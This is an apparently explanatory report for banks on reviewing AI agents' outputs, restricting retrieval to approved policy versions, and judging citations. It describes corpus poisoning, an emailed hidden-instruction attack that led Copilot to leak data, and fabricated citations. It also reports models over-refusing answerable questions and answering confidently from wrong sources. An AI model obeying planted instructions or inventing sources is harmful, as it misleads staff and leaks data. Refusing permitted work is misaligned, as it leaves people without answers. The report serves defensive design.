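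Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. Physicians randomly assigned to receive suggestions containing serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. This should worry a bank that relies on a training module to meet its oversight duties.

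Showing reviewers the evidence helps on average but can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes but abandoned 23 correct answers.

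In 48 of these decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the system kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a reviewer who sees a source that looks relevant may stop looking for mistakes.

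It's also unclear how much showing a model's reasoning helps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its top diagnosis 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the other two groups with AI advice.

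Part of this advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning among cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, revealing the model's reasoning didn't help physicians recover from a biased answer either. The bank therefore can't assume that officers will review the agent's recommendations better if they see its reasoning.

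Reviewers can also reject good advice. The most relevant evidence for the bank comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, for which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

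The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which they were using. They followed neither closely. Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The generic system still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

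An officer who often overrules the agent may not be a good reviewer, because some of the overruled recommendations may have been correct. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. They made both mistakes less often with a system whose tool use they could check. The bank needs to know both how often officers stop a wrong recommendation and how often they accept a correct one.

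### When review worked

Some trials are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI assistance. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting a wrong prediction made the pathologist's diagnosis worse in only 12. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without help. But the AI's error rate of about 2 percent is much closer to that of ordinary work than the rates in most of these experiments, and assistance improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

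Review also works well for medical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A likely reason is that the reviewer can compare the draft with something independent, such as a recording or their own memory of the consultation. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. For the furniture maker's loan, this suggests the officer should have the original accounts open next to the agent's summary.

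In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning could reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. The warning combined a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

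The experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. If most of the benefit came from the traffic light, it depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. A green light on a wrong recommendation might make the reviewer less careful than no light at all.

The order of work may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. This would favour asking the credit officer for a provisional answer before revealing the agent's. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether physicians received its output first or second. Physicians working with the AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone.

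Physicians in ordinary practice may also be more independent than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

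### How many errors does review remove?

Suppose, as an illustration, that the bank's agents produce 1,000 outputs a day, of which 3 percent are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong outputs they see. The number of errors left is:

**errors left = errors × (1 − share of errors that reach a reviewer × catch rate)**

If reviewers read everything, all 30 errors reach them and they catch 18, leaving 12. If they read a random 10 percent, about three errors reach them and they catch about two.

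The bank can catch more errors by choosing which outputs to read. Suppose it picks the 100 riskiest, using signs such as missing documents, unusual amounts or a result that differs from the scoring model's, and these 100 contain half the errors.

| Method | Outputs read | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Random sample | 100 | 3 | 1.8 | 28.2 |
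| Riskiest outputs | 100 | 15 | 9 | 21 |

For the same amount of reading, the reviewers catch five times as many errors as they would with a random sample. The bank can also select outputs where a mistake would cause serious harm, so the reviewers may prevent more than five times as much harm.

Reading everything looks best in the table only because the catch rate is held at 60 percent. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 outputs a day would take 75 hours, so the bank would need ten full-time reviewers. If it employs only five, they will have to hurry. If their catch rate fell to 30 percent, they would catch nine errors, no more than one careful person would catch by reading the 100 riskiest outputs.

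The result for risk-based selection depends on the assumption that the riskiest tenth contains half the errors. If the agent's worst mistakes look ordinary, the selection will miss them. The bank should therefore also read a small random sample of the remaining 900 outputs, mainly to check whether its signs of risk still predict errors.

The bank can also underestimate its error rate from a random sample, because reviewers miss some errors. If 3 percent of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, they will find 1.8 errors on average in 100 outputs and report a rate of 1.8 percent. The bank can correct this figure by dividing it by the catch rate of 0.6, but only if it has measured that rate.

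A second reviewer working independently would catch about seven of the 12 errors left after full review. In practice, both reviewers are likely to miss the same plausible-looking mistakes, and the second may read less carefully after seeing the first's signature.

### Invented sources in court and in government

In the medical trials, reviewers looked at the AI's answer and some found it convincing. The failure was simpler in two well-known cases from 2025, where people approved documents without opening the sources.

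In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a homeless man challenged a London council's failure to house him. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that didn't exist. When the council's lawyers said they couldn't find them, the man's law centre treated the citations as cosmetic errors. The barrister denied using AI to write the argument. The High Court concluded in June 2025 that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. It referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators but chose not to start contempt proceedings.

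Alongside it, the court heard *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. In both cases, a qualified professional's approval should have been a check on the document but wasn't. The court said that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical measures.

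Deloitte, the consulting firm, had similar trouble with a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version issued in October 2025, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

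Both Deloitte and the department could have found the errors before publication. Rudge found them because he knew the field well enough to be suspicious of a book a colleague had supposedly written. Most reviewers don't know the field that well, and an invented reference looks like a real one. But anyone can search for a title, so an organisation can make checking references routine. For example, it could require the person who signs a document to attach the page that supports each quotation. Automatic citation checks may help when there are many references.

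Court filings with fabricated citations are no longer unusual. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior Australian barrister who apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing AI-invented judgments in a murder case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and say the number is growing each year, despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless lawyers.

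Regulators have responded by placing more responsibility on the person who signs. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing vouch that its citations and quotations aren't fabricated. Such rules make it clear whom to punish, but it is uncertain whether they lead to more checking. The growth in fabricated citations might mean that sanctions don't work, or only that many more people now use AI to write court documents.

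### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known criticism of human oversight in a 2022 article on government algorithms. Green examined 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make a flawed algorithm look acceptable because a person is supposedly watching it, and they shift responsibility from the officials and companies that chose the algorithm to the employee at the end of the process.

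The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The operator of the car that killed Herzberg is a partial example. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which was testing the car. The operator had been looking at a phone and so was not blameless, but US accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its operators when their inattention was predictable.

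If a bank gives a credit officer 200 recommendations to review in a three-hour morning, the officer has 54 seconds for each. If one turns out to be discriminatory, the log will show the officer's name next to "refusal confirmed", but it may not show the manager who set the target.

One reply is that this objection applies to badly designed review. An organisation can give reviewers more time, original documents and warnings about doubtful cases, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial with some success. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws similar conclusions from the experiment with bankers and recruiters. It recommends setting guidelines on when to override the AI, giving reviewers data on their own performance and continuously monitoring the results.

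This reply is persuasive only if someone measures whether the changes work, and Green and more optimistic writers largely agree on that. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, argued that organisations should use human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

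A bank can measure the catch rate by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners. Over a month, it could mix 50 recommendations with known mistakes into the officers' ordinary work and make sure none reached a customer. If the officers stopped 30, their catch rate would be about 60 percent, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from 46 to 72 percent. The bank should also check how many correct recommendations the officers overruled, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

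Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Officers who learn to spot crude arithmetic mistakes may still miss a payment history that belongs to a different person with the same name. Errors that customers later report are a useful source of test cases.

If the officers stop only 10 of the 50, the bank can give them fewer cases or better documents and repeat the test. If that doesn't help, the bank should stop treating their signatures as a control. It could still, for example, let the agent recommend approving small loans and have an analyst who hasn't seen the agent's answer assess every application the agent would refuse.

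## How can answers be drawn only from approved documents?

A credit officer can check an agent's recommendation against the bank's policy only if the officer and the agent are both using the right version. By controlling what the agent's search software can find, the bank can prevent many errors before anyone reviews the output. For this it needs a governed corpus, a collection of documents in which it controls how documents are added, versioned, accessed and withdrawn.

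### One policy from draft to archive

Suppose the furniture maker's bank lends in Ireland and Belgium and wants to change its rule on lending to young companies. The new version of the policy goes through these steps:

| Step | Who owns it | Existing practice it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Write the new version | Author in the credit policy team | Controlled documents |
| Approve it for a stated use | Head of credit risk | Pre-approval of promotional material |
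| Record its effective date, products, countries and readers | Document owner in the policy team | Controlled documents |
| Divide it into passages and index them | Search engineers | Cataloguing, loosely |
| Retrieve passages for a question | Search engineers, with the agent's sponsor | Access control |
| Replace the old version | Document owner | Controlled documents |
| Withdraw and archive the old version | Records manager | Records management |

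Drug makers are especially strict about controlled documents. They give each manufacturing procedure a number, a version, an approver's signature and an effective date. When a new version takes effect, they remove the old copies from the factory floor, because a worker who follows last year's procedure can spoil a batch. Organisations should likewise remove old versions from an AI system's search index so that the system doesn't draw answers from them.

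Someone who pre-approves promotional material accepts an exact text for a stated audience. In Britain, for example, the drug industry's code generally requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify promotional material before a company uses it. Similarly, a manager who approves a credit policy for branch staff hasn't approved it for customers.

When a policy is replaced, records management requires the organisation to remove the old version from the live index but keep it in the archive, where an investigator can find it later.

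Software divides the policy into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The effective date and access list usually belong to the whole file, so a passage has neither unless the software copies them onto it. Microsoft tells customers of its search service to put the access list on every passage. Dividing the text can also separate a rule from its exception, so the document owner should check the passages before the system uses them.

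Replacing a document version can go wrong if the bank keeps documents' details in one database and their embeddings in another. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the two updates, and no gap when a single database made both changes. A gap this short will rarely matter at a bank, but an update that fails halfway could leave the old text searchable for weeks.

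*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that an organisation's revoked policy passes every check of its origin, because it really is the organisation's policy. The software therefore also has to check whether a passage is still valid each time it reads it.

### Which passages are eligible?

The selection rule has four conditions:

**eligible = approved ∧ in force at the time of the question ∧ applies to this product and jurisdiction ∧ readable by this user**

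The symbol ∧ means "and", so a passage that fails any condition is excluded, however well it matches the question. The software ranks only the remaining passages by relevance.

On 3 December 2026, an employee in a bank's Dublin branch asks, "Can we lend to a company that has been trading for only 15 months?" The bank has approved four versions of its business lending policy. The similarity scores are invented, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

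| Version | Minimum trading history | In force | Country | Readers | Similarity | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 months | January 2025 to June 2026 | Ireland | All staff | 0.92 | No: expired |
| 4 | 12 months | July to December 2026 | Ireland | All staff | 0.85 | Yes |
| 4 (Belgium) | 36 months | From July 2026 | Belgium | All staff | 0.89 | No: wrong country |
| 5 | 18 months | From January 2027 | Ireland | Policy team | 0.87 | No: not yet in force, not readable |

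Version 3 is the closest match because its wording happens to resemble the employee's question. An agent that relied on similarity would wrongly answer no. Only version 4, which has the lowest similarity score of the four, supports the correct answer, which is yes.

Choosing the newest document would also fail, because the newest is version 5. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes a preference for recent documents, which adjusts the ranking, from supersession, which determines whether a document is valid. Sorting by date can't replace the rule because publication and effective dates often differ in legal and regulatory texts.

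The scores in the example are realistically close, because successive versions of a policy use nearly the same words. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a test in which a system that tracked versions answered 90 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for ordinary retrieval. *VersionRAG* (2025), which introduced that system, says that letting an agent search repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because the agent only retrieves more conflicting versions.

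A bank can usually fill in the dates the rule needs. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that regulatory documents often give effective periods and amendment dates in their metadata or in standard wording. But some questions need the documents that were in force on an earlier date. If a customer asks what it costs to repay a loan signed in 2025, the terms in force then may still apply.

In a database, the whole rule can be one query:

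```
SELECT passage FROM corpus
WHERE status = 'approved'
  AND valid_from <= '2026-12-03'
  AND valid_until >= '2026-12-03'
  AND product = 'business-loan'
  AND country = 'IE'
  AND 'employee-031' = ANY(readers)
ORDER BY distance_from_question
LIMIT 5;
```

Budigi and Sirigiri propose a similar query, but theirs selects documents updated in the last 60 days. That works for someone who wants recent news, but it would exclude version 4 for the Dublin employee because the bank hasn't updated it since the summer.

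The bank should also log why the software excluded a passage. Sure recommends recording a reason for each decision to allow, deny or redact a source. An investigator could then see that the search found version 3 and rejected it as expired.

### Filtering before or after the search

The query above filters documents before ranking them. Many systems instead rank all documents, take a shortlist and then delete the ones the user may not read.

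A permission filter is far better than none. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) gave three invented departments 100 documents each and made 300 attempts to get at another department's documents. Between 98 and 100 percent of the attempts succeeded without a permission filter, and none succeeded with one. The filter, which works outside the model, also stopped all 90 attempts to talk the system into revealing documents.

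Filtering by permission after the search can lose material the user is allowed to see. Suppose the Dublin employee may read 200 of the corpus's 20,000 passages, and the software shortlists the 25 closest to the question. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that all 25 are off limits to the employee is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78 percent. The employee would then be told, wrongly, that the bank has no policy on the subject.

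Arceo and Narsing measured this effect with a shortlist five times as long as the final list:

| Passages in the corpus | Share of the right passages found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

The researchers used synthetic data, and a real archive may lose less. They report that databases that can filter during the search don't have this problem at any of these sizes. Missing a document can be as harmful as leaking one. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) gives the example of a clinical search that misses a record the doctor was entitled to see, which could change the treatment.

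Filtering after retrieval can also leak forbidden passages, because the database has already released them when the filter runs and a single bug can pass them to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore rates this method as insufficient on its own. Budigi and Sirigiri simulated such bugs and found leaks in 0.2 percent of 1,000 queries, compared with none when the database did the filtering. The 0.2 percent depends on which bugs they chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of the rate at a real bank.

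Filtering first can cause fast search software to miss the right passages. The software follows links between similar passages instead of comparing the question with every one. If the user may read very few passages, it can run out of permitted links before it reaches the right one. *RACORN* (2026) found that one such method missed most of the right passages when under 1 percent of the corpus passed the filter. If an employee may read only 200 passages, the software can simply compare the question with all of them.

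Filtering first also leaks if the labels are wrong. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting these systems, reports that some defences become vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of documents carry corrupted labels. Software that tries to detect confidential content automatically is weaker still. In one study the survey covers, such a filter's detection rate fell to 74 percent when users did not name the confidential project.

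A third option is a separate index for each group of users. A search of the branch index can't return the fraud team's notes because they aren't in it. But if five groups share a policy, the bank has to store five copies and replace them all when the policy changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the methods, with a filter in the search, a backup filter behind it, and separate storage for the most restricted documents. That seems right for a bank, because a mistake in one layer doesn't immediately expose a document.

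### Out-of-date permissions and over-shared files

The reader list in the index is usually a copy, because the system that stores the files controls their permissions. Suppose the bank removes branch staff's access to a folder of 400 files about customers in financial difficulty, and the files inherit their permissions from the folder. In the current preview of Microsoft's search service, the indexer's next run detects permission changes on files that have their own permissions, but it doesn't automatically detect permission changes on a folder or site. Until an administrator requests a refresh, branch staff can still find all 400 files through search.

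Group membership can go out of date in the same way. Amazon's service works out a user's groups from data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. An employee who left the fraud team this morning may therefore keep the team's access until the next collection. For sensitive files, the bank can check permissions in the original system when an employee asks a question, an option Microsoft also offers.

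Even up-to-date permissions are often too broad. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. A redundancy plan might sit on such a site for years without harm because nobody knows to look for it, but an AI search can find it when an employee asks for help with next year's goals.

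Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that companies had relied on friction to deter curious people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". The worry is widespread. Palmer (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* that two-thirds of organisations in a CoreView survey had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data. CoreView sells tools for managing Microsoft's software.

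Blocking rules can fail too. Organisations can tell Microsoft's Copilot Chat not to process emails labelled confidential, but on 21 January 2026 customers reported that it was using them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

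The emails were in users' own folders, so the error by itself didn't show anyone a message they couldn't already open. But it broke a separate rule that the AI system must not use certain text, even when the user may read it. A law firm might need such a rule for privileged advice. Office365ITPros points out that confidential emails end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder would have been easy. A bank can run a similar test itself by putting a labelled dummy file in each type of folder and searching for it every day.

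The same article reports that when the block worked, Copilot responded to a question about a fictitious project by saying it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This was harmless because the person asking had written the email. A stranger to the project, however, would learn from the same reply that the project existed. When a document is forbidden, it is safer to give the user the reply they would get if the document didn't exist.

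A governed corpus avoids much of the over-sharing problem because files stay out until someone approves them. An unapproved redundancy plan, for example, never enters the index, whatever its sharing settings. However, staff also can't search the thousands of useful files that nobody has approved yet.

### How a tampered document spreads

These checks work only if the approved text is still the text the approver read. Suppose someone with editing rights changes "12 months" to "2 months" in version 4. The passage still meets all four conditions. If staff ask 60 questions a day that depend on it and nobody notices the change for five working days, the system gives 300 wrong answers, each citing a genuine policy. Employees will have pasted some of them into emails and loan proposals. If the bank also indexes those, the system can keep retrieving the false rule after the policy team corrects the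 original.

An attacker who can add documents to a collection can change a system's answers without editing any existing document. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. The researchers wrote those texts to match the question closely, so the system ranked them highly.

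Planted text can also contain instructions, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that even a low-security document can carry them. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed this kind of attack. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email and send internal data out, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

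The bank can detect edits by storing a hash of the text at approval and comparing it with a hash of the text in the index. This would catch the change to "2 months", but not a false rule that the approver had approved. The bank should also keep incoming emails and customers' documents out of the policy corpus, and index AI-written answers only if someone approves them like any other document. If the log records which passages each answer used, the bank can find all 300 employees' questions and correct the answers.

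### Why retrieval doesn't confine the model

Even a perfect corpus controls only what the bank gives the model. Retrieval adds text to the model's input but doesn't remove what the model learned in training, a limit Arceo and Narsing acknowledge in their own design. If version 4 doesn't mention guarantees, the model can supply a rule it learned from another bank's website and state it just as confidently.

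Training a model further on the bank's own documents makes access harder to control, because the permission filter doesn't apply to what the model has learned. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes limiting such a model to people who may read every document in its training set. Few documents at a large bank would be open to all staff, so a model for everyone could be trained only on those few.

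The model may also blend sources or answer when the search found nothing useful. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested both problems with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. They gave 27 models a collection of pages from before April 2025, then asked 700 questions that the pages could answer and 300 about features documented only later. The correct response to those 300 questions was to admit not knowing.

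| Method | Admitted not knowing, when that was right | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval helped a great deal, but after one search the models still mishandled more than two in five of the unanswerable questions. Letting them search again made them less likely to decline to answer and barely more accurate. In one case, a model at first correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. A bank's agent could similarly answer a question about one loan product from a passage about another with a similar name.

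Some models instead answered that the new feature did not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, which wasn't in the pages, one model answered that there was no such item and that it would give zero protection, when the correct figure was four points. A bank employee who asks about a savings account launched yesterday might likewise be told that the bank offers no such account.

The models were tested on *Minecraft* rather than banking and could use information from their training, so a bank that forbids this may get different rates. The bank has little reason to expect a better model to solve the problem, because Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it gives an answer such as "I don't know".

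### Refusals, extracts and fixed answers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to refuse when the passages don't support an answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that earlier work on small models found this instruction works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. If the search returns the Belgian policy for a Dublin question, the policy appears to support an answer, so the instruction gives the model no grounds to refuse. The eligibility rule therefore has to remove misleading passages before the model receives them. If no passages remain, ordinary software can refuse without calling the model.

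Models also refuse questions they could have answered. *MARO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models working from supplied documents were often either overconfident or overcautious. Thakur and colleagues report a severe trade-off in a small model that developers had trained to abstain. It declined to answer in 89.3 percent of the cases where it should have, up from 35.7 percent before the training, but attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions. At those rates, if a bank's staff asked 1,000 questions a day and the corpus could answer 900, the model would correctly decline about 89 unanswerable questions but also refuse about 508 answerable ones.

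Figures from banking are less extreme. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a model for banks' customer assistants and tested it on 258 questions, some of them unanswerable. It refused 12.0 percent. The model they started from refused 4.3 percent, which they consider unsafe, and GPT-4.1 refused 20.2 percent, which they consider too many. These rates don't show whether the models refused the right questions. In a related test, the model trained with their best method refused about 34 questions, and only 56 percent of those refusals were correct, so about 15 were mistakes.

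At a large US credit union, 13.7 percent of 2,253 customer queries remained unresolved with the new model, down from 20.7 percent with the old one. "Unresolved" covers more than refusals, and the researchers work for the supplier, but a bank can still use the figure as a rough guide to how many questions will need a person.

A stricter remedy is to show only quoted extracts. The model chooses a passage, and ordinary software copies it word for word. This stops the model from inventing a rule, but it can still choose the wrong passage, and the employee has to interpret the text. The system also can't answer a question if the search misses the relevant passage. In the *Minecraft* test, the target passage was missing from the top five search results for 9 percent of answerable questions, so a system limited to quoting those five couldn't have shown it. Questions that need two passages combined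 would add to these failures.

Fixed approved answers give the bank the most control. Staff write a reply to each common question, a qualified person approves the wording, and the model only matches the customer's question to a reply. Of the possible designs, this one most closely extends the pre-approval of promotional material, because the customer sees the exact text that person approved. The model can still pick the wrong reply, so the bank has to test the matching.

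The amount of work left for employees depends on how repetitive the questions are. Suppose 150 approved replies cover 80 percent of 500 daily questions. The other 100 go to employees, even though the answers to many of them may be in the policy. When the policy changes, someone also has to find and reapprove every reply that relied on it.

A bank can use different designs for different purposes. It could use fixed answers for customers' questions about fees and complaints, where a wrong word may bind the bank, and extracts for staff who are deciding on a loan. Generated answers, with refusal as a fallback, suit employees who know the subject and can open the policy themselves. In each case, the bank should send unanswered questions to a person and give the document owner a list of them. If 40 employees ask about companies that have changed their legal form and the system refuses every time,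 the policy team can see that it needs to add guidance on the subject.

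## How reliably do citations show where an answer came from?

A model can mix passages it retrieved with things it learned in training, and readers can't tell which is which from the text alone. Citations are meant to show them. Suppose the employee in the Dublin branch asks whether the bank can lend to a company that has traded for 15 months, and the system answers, "Yes. The minimum is 12 months." A small number after the answer links to section 2.1 of the business lending policy, version 4.

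That number can seem to settle four questions:

- Does the source exist?
- Does the passage support the statement?
- Had the bank approved the source, and was it in force?
- Did the model use the passage to produce the answer?

People use the word "traceability" for all four. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It argues that an ordinary citation often shows only that the source exists.

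The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links that ten AI systems gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent. The check is even simpler inside a bank, because software can reject any citation to a passage that the search didn't return, a protection that the lawyers who filed invented cases did not have.

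Checking whether a cited passage supports a statement means reading the passage, which takes longer and sometimes needs expertise. Checking whether the cited version is approved means looking it up in the bank's register of versions, because the text doesn't show this. Version 3 of the policy, for example, supports the statement "the minimum is 24 months" whether or not that version is approved.

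Even when an answer is right, it matters whether the model used the passage it cites. Suppose 12 months is a common rule at other banks, and the model produced it from memory and then attached the passage that agreed. When version 5 of the bank's policy raises the minimum to 18 months in January, the model may go on answering 12.

### How software attaches a citation

The most common method is to have the model cite sources as it writes. Software numbers the retrieved passages and gives them to the model with an instruction to put the right number after each statement. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, so they can be wrong or missing. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models consistently failed to cite all the relevant documents. On a set of biomedical questions that each came with five documents, the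 models cited only the first two in 81.8 percent of cases.

Alternatively, the model writes the answer without citations and software adds them afterwards. The software splits the answer into sentences, searches for the passage closest to each and attaches it. The closest passage may not support the sentence, and may even contradict it. For example, "A company must have traded for 12 months" is very close to "a company need not have traded for 12 months". The citation also can't show where the sentence came from, because the software searches for a passage only after the sentence is written.

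Adding citations after an answer is written can also hide errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that a legal research tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out cases that its own database flagged as bad law. If so, the tool kept the false statement but removed the citation, which was the reader's only warning.

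A stricter method assembles the answer from exact quotations. The model picks the passages, and ordinary software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the source. This prevents invented wording, but the system often can't find a sentence that answers the question on its own. In tests reported in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, a model could try again up to three times when its evidence was invalid, after which the software declined to answer. On one set of questions, it declined about 40 percent of the time.

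An accurate extract can also mislead. One tool that Magesh and colleagues tested described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a real judgment that discussed the law but also struck it down. A bank's system could make the same mistake by quoting an old rule from a policy that goes on to replace it.

The last method uses a second model to check the answer against its sources. Software splits the answer into separate statements and pairs each with its cited passage. The second model then checks whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. The system can then delete or rewrite the statements that fail, or send them to a person. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking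 every claim separately, because a long answer written from good sources can still contain false claims.

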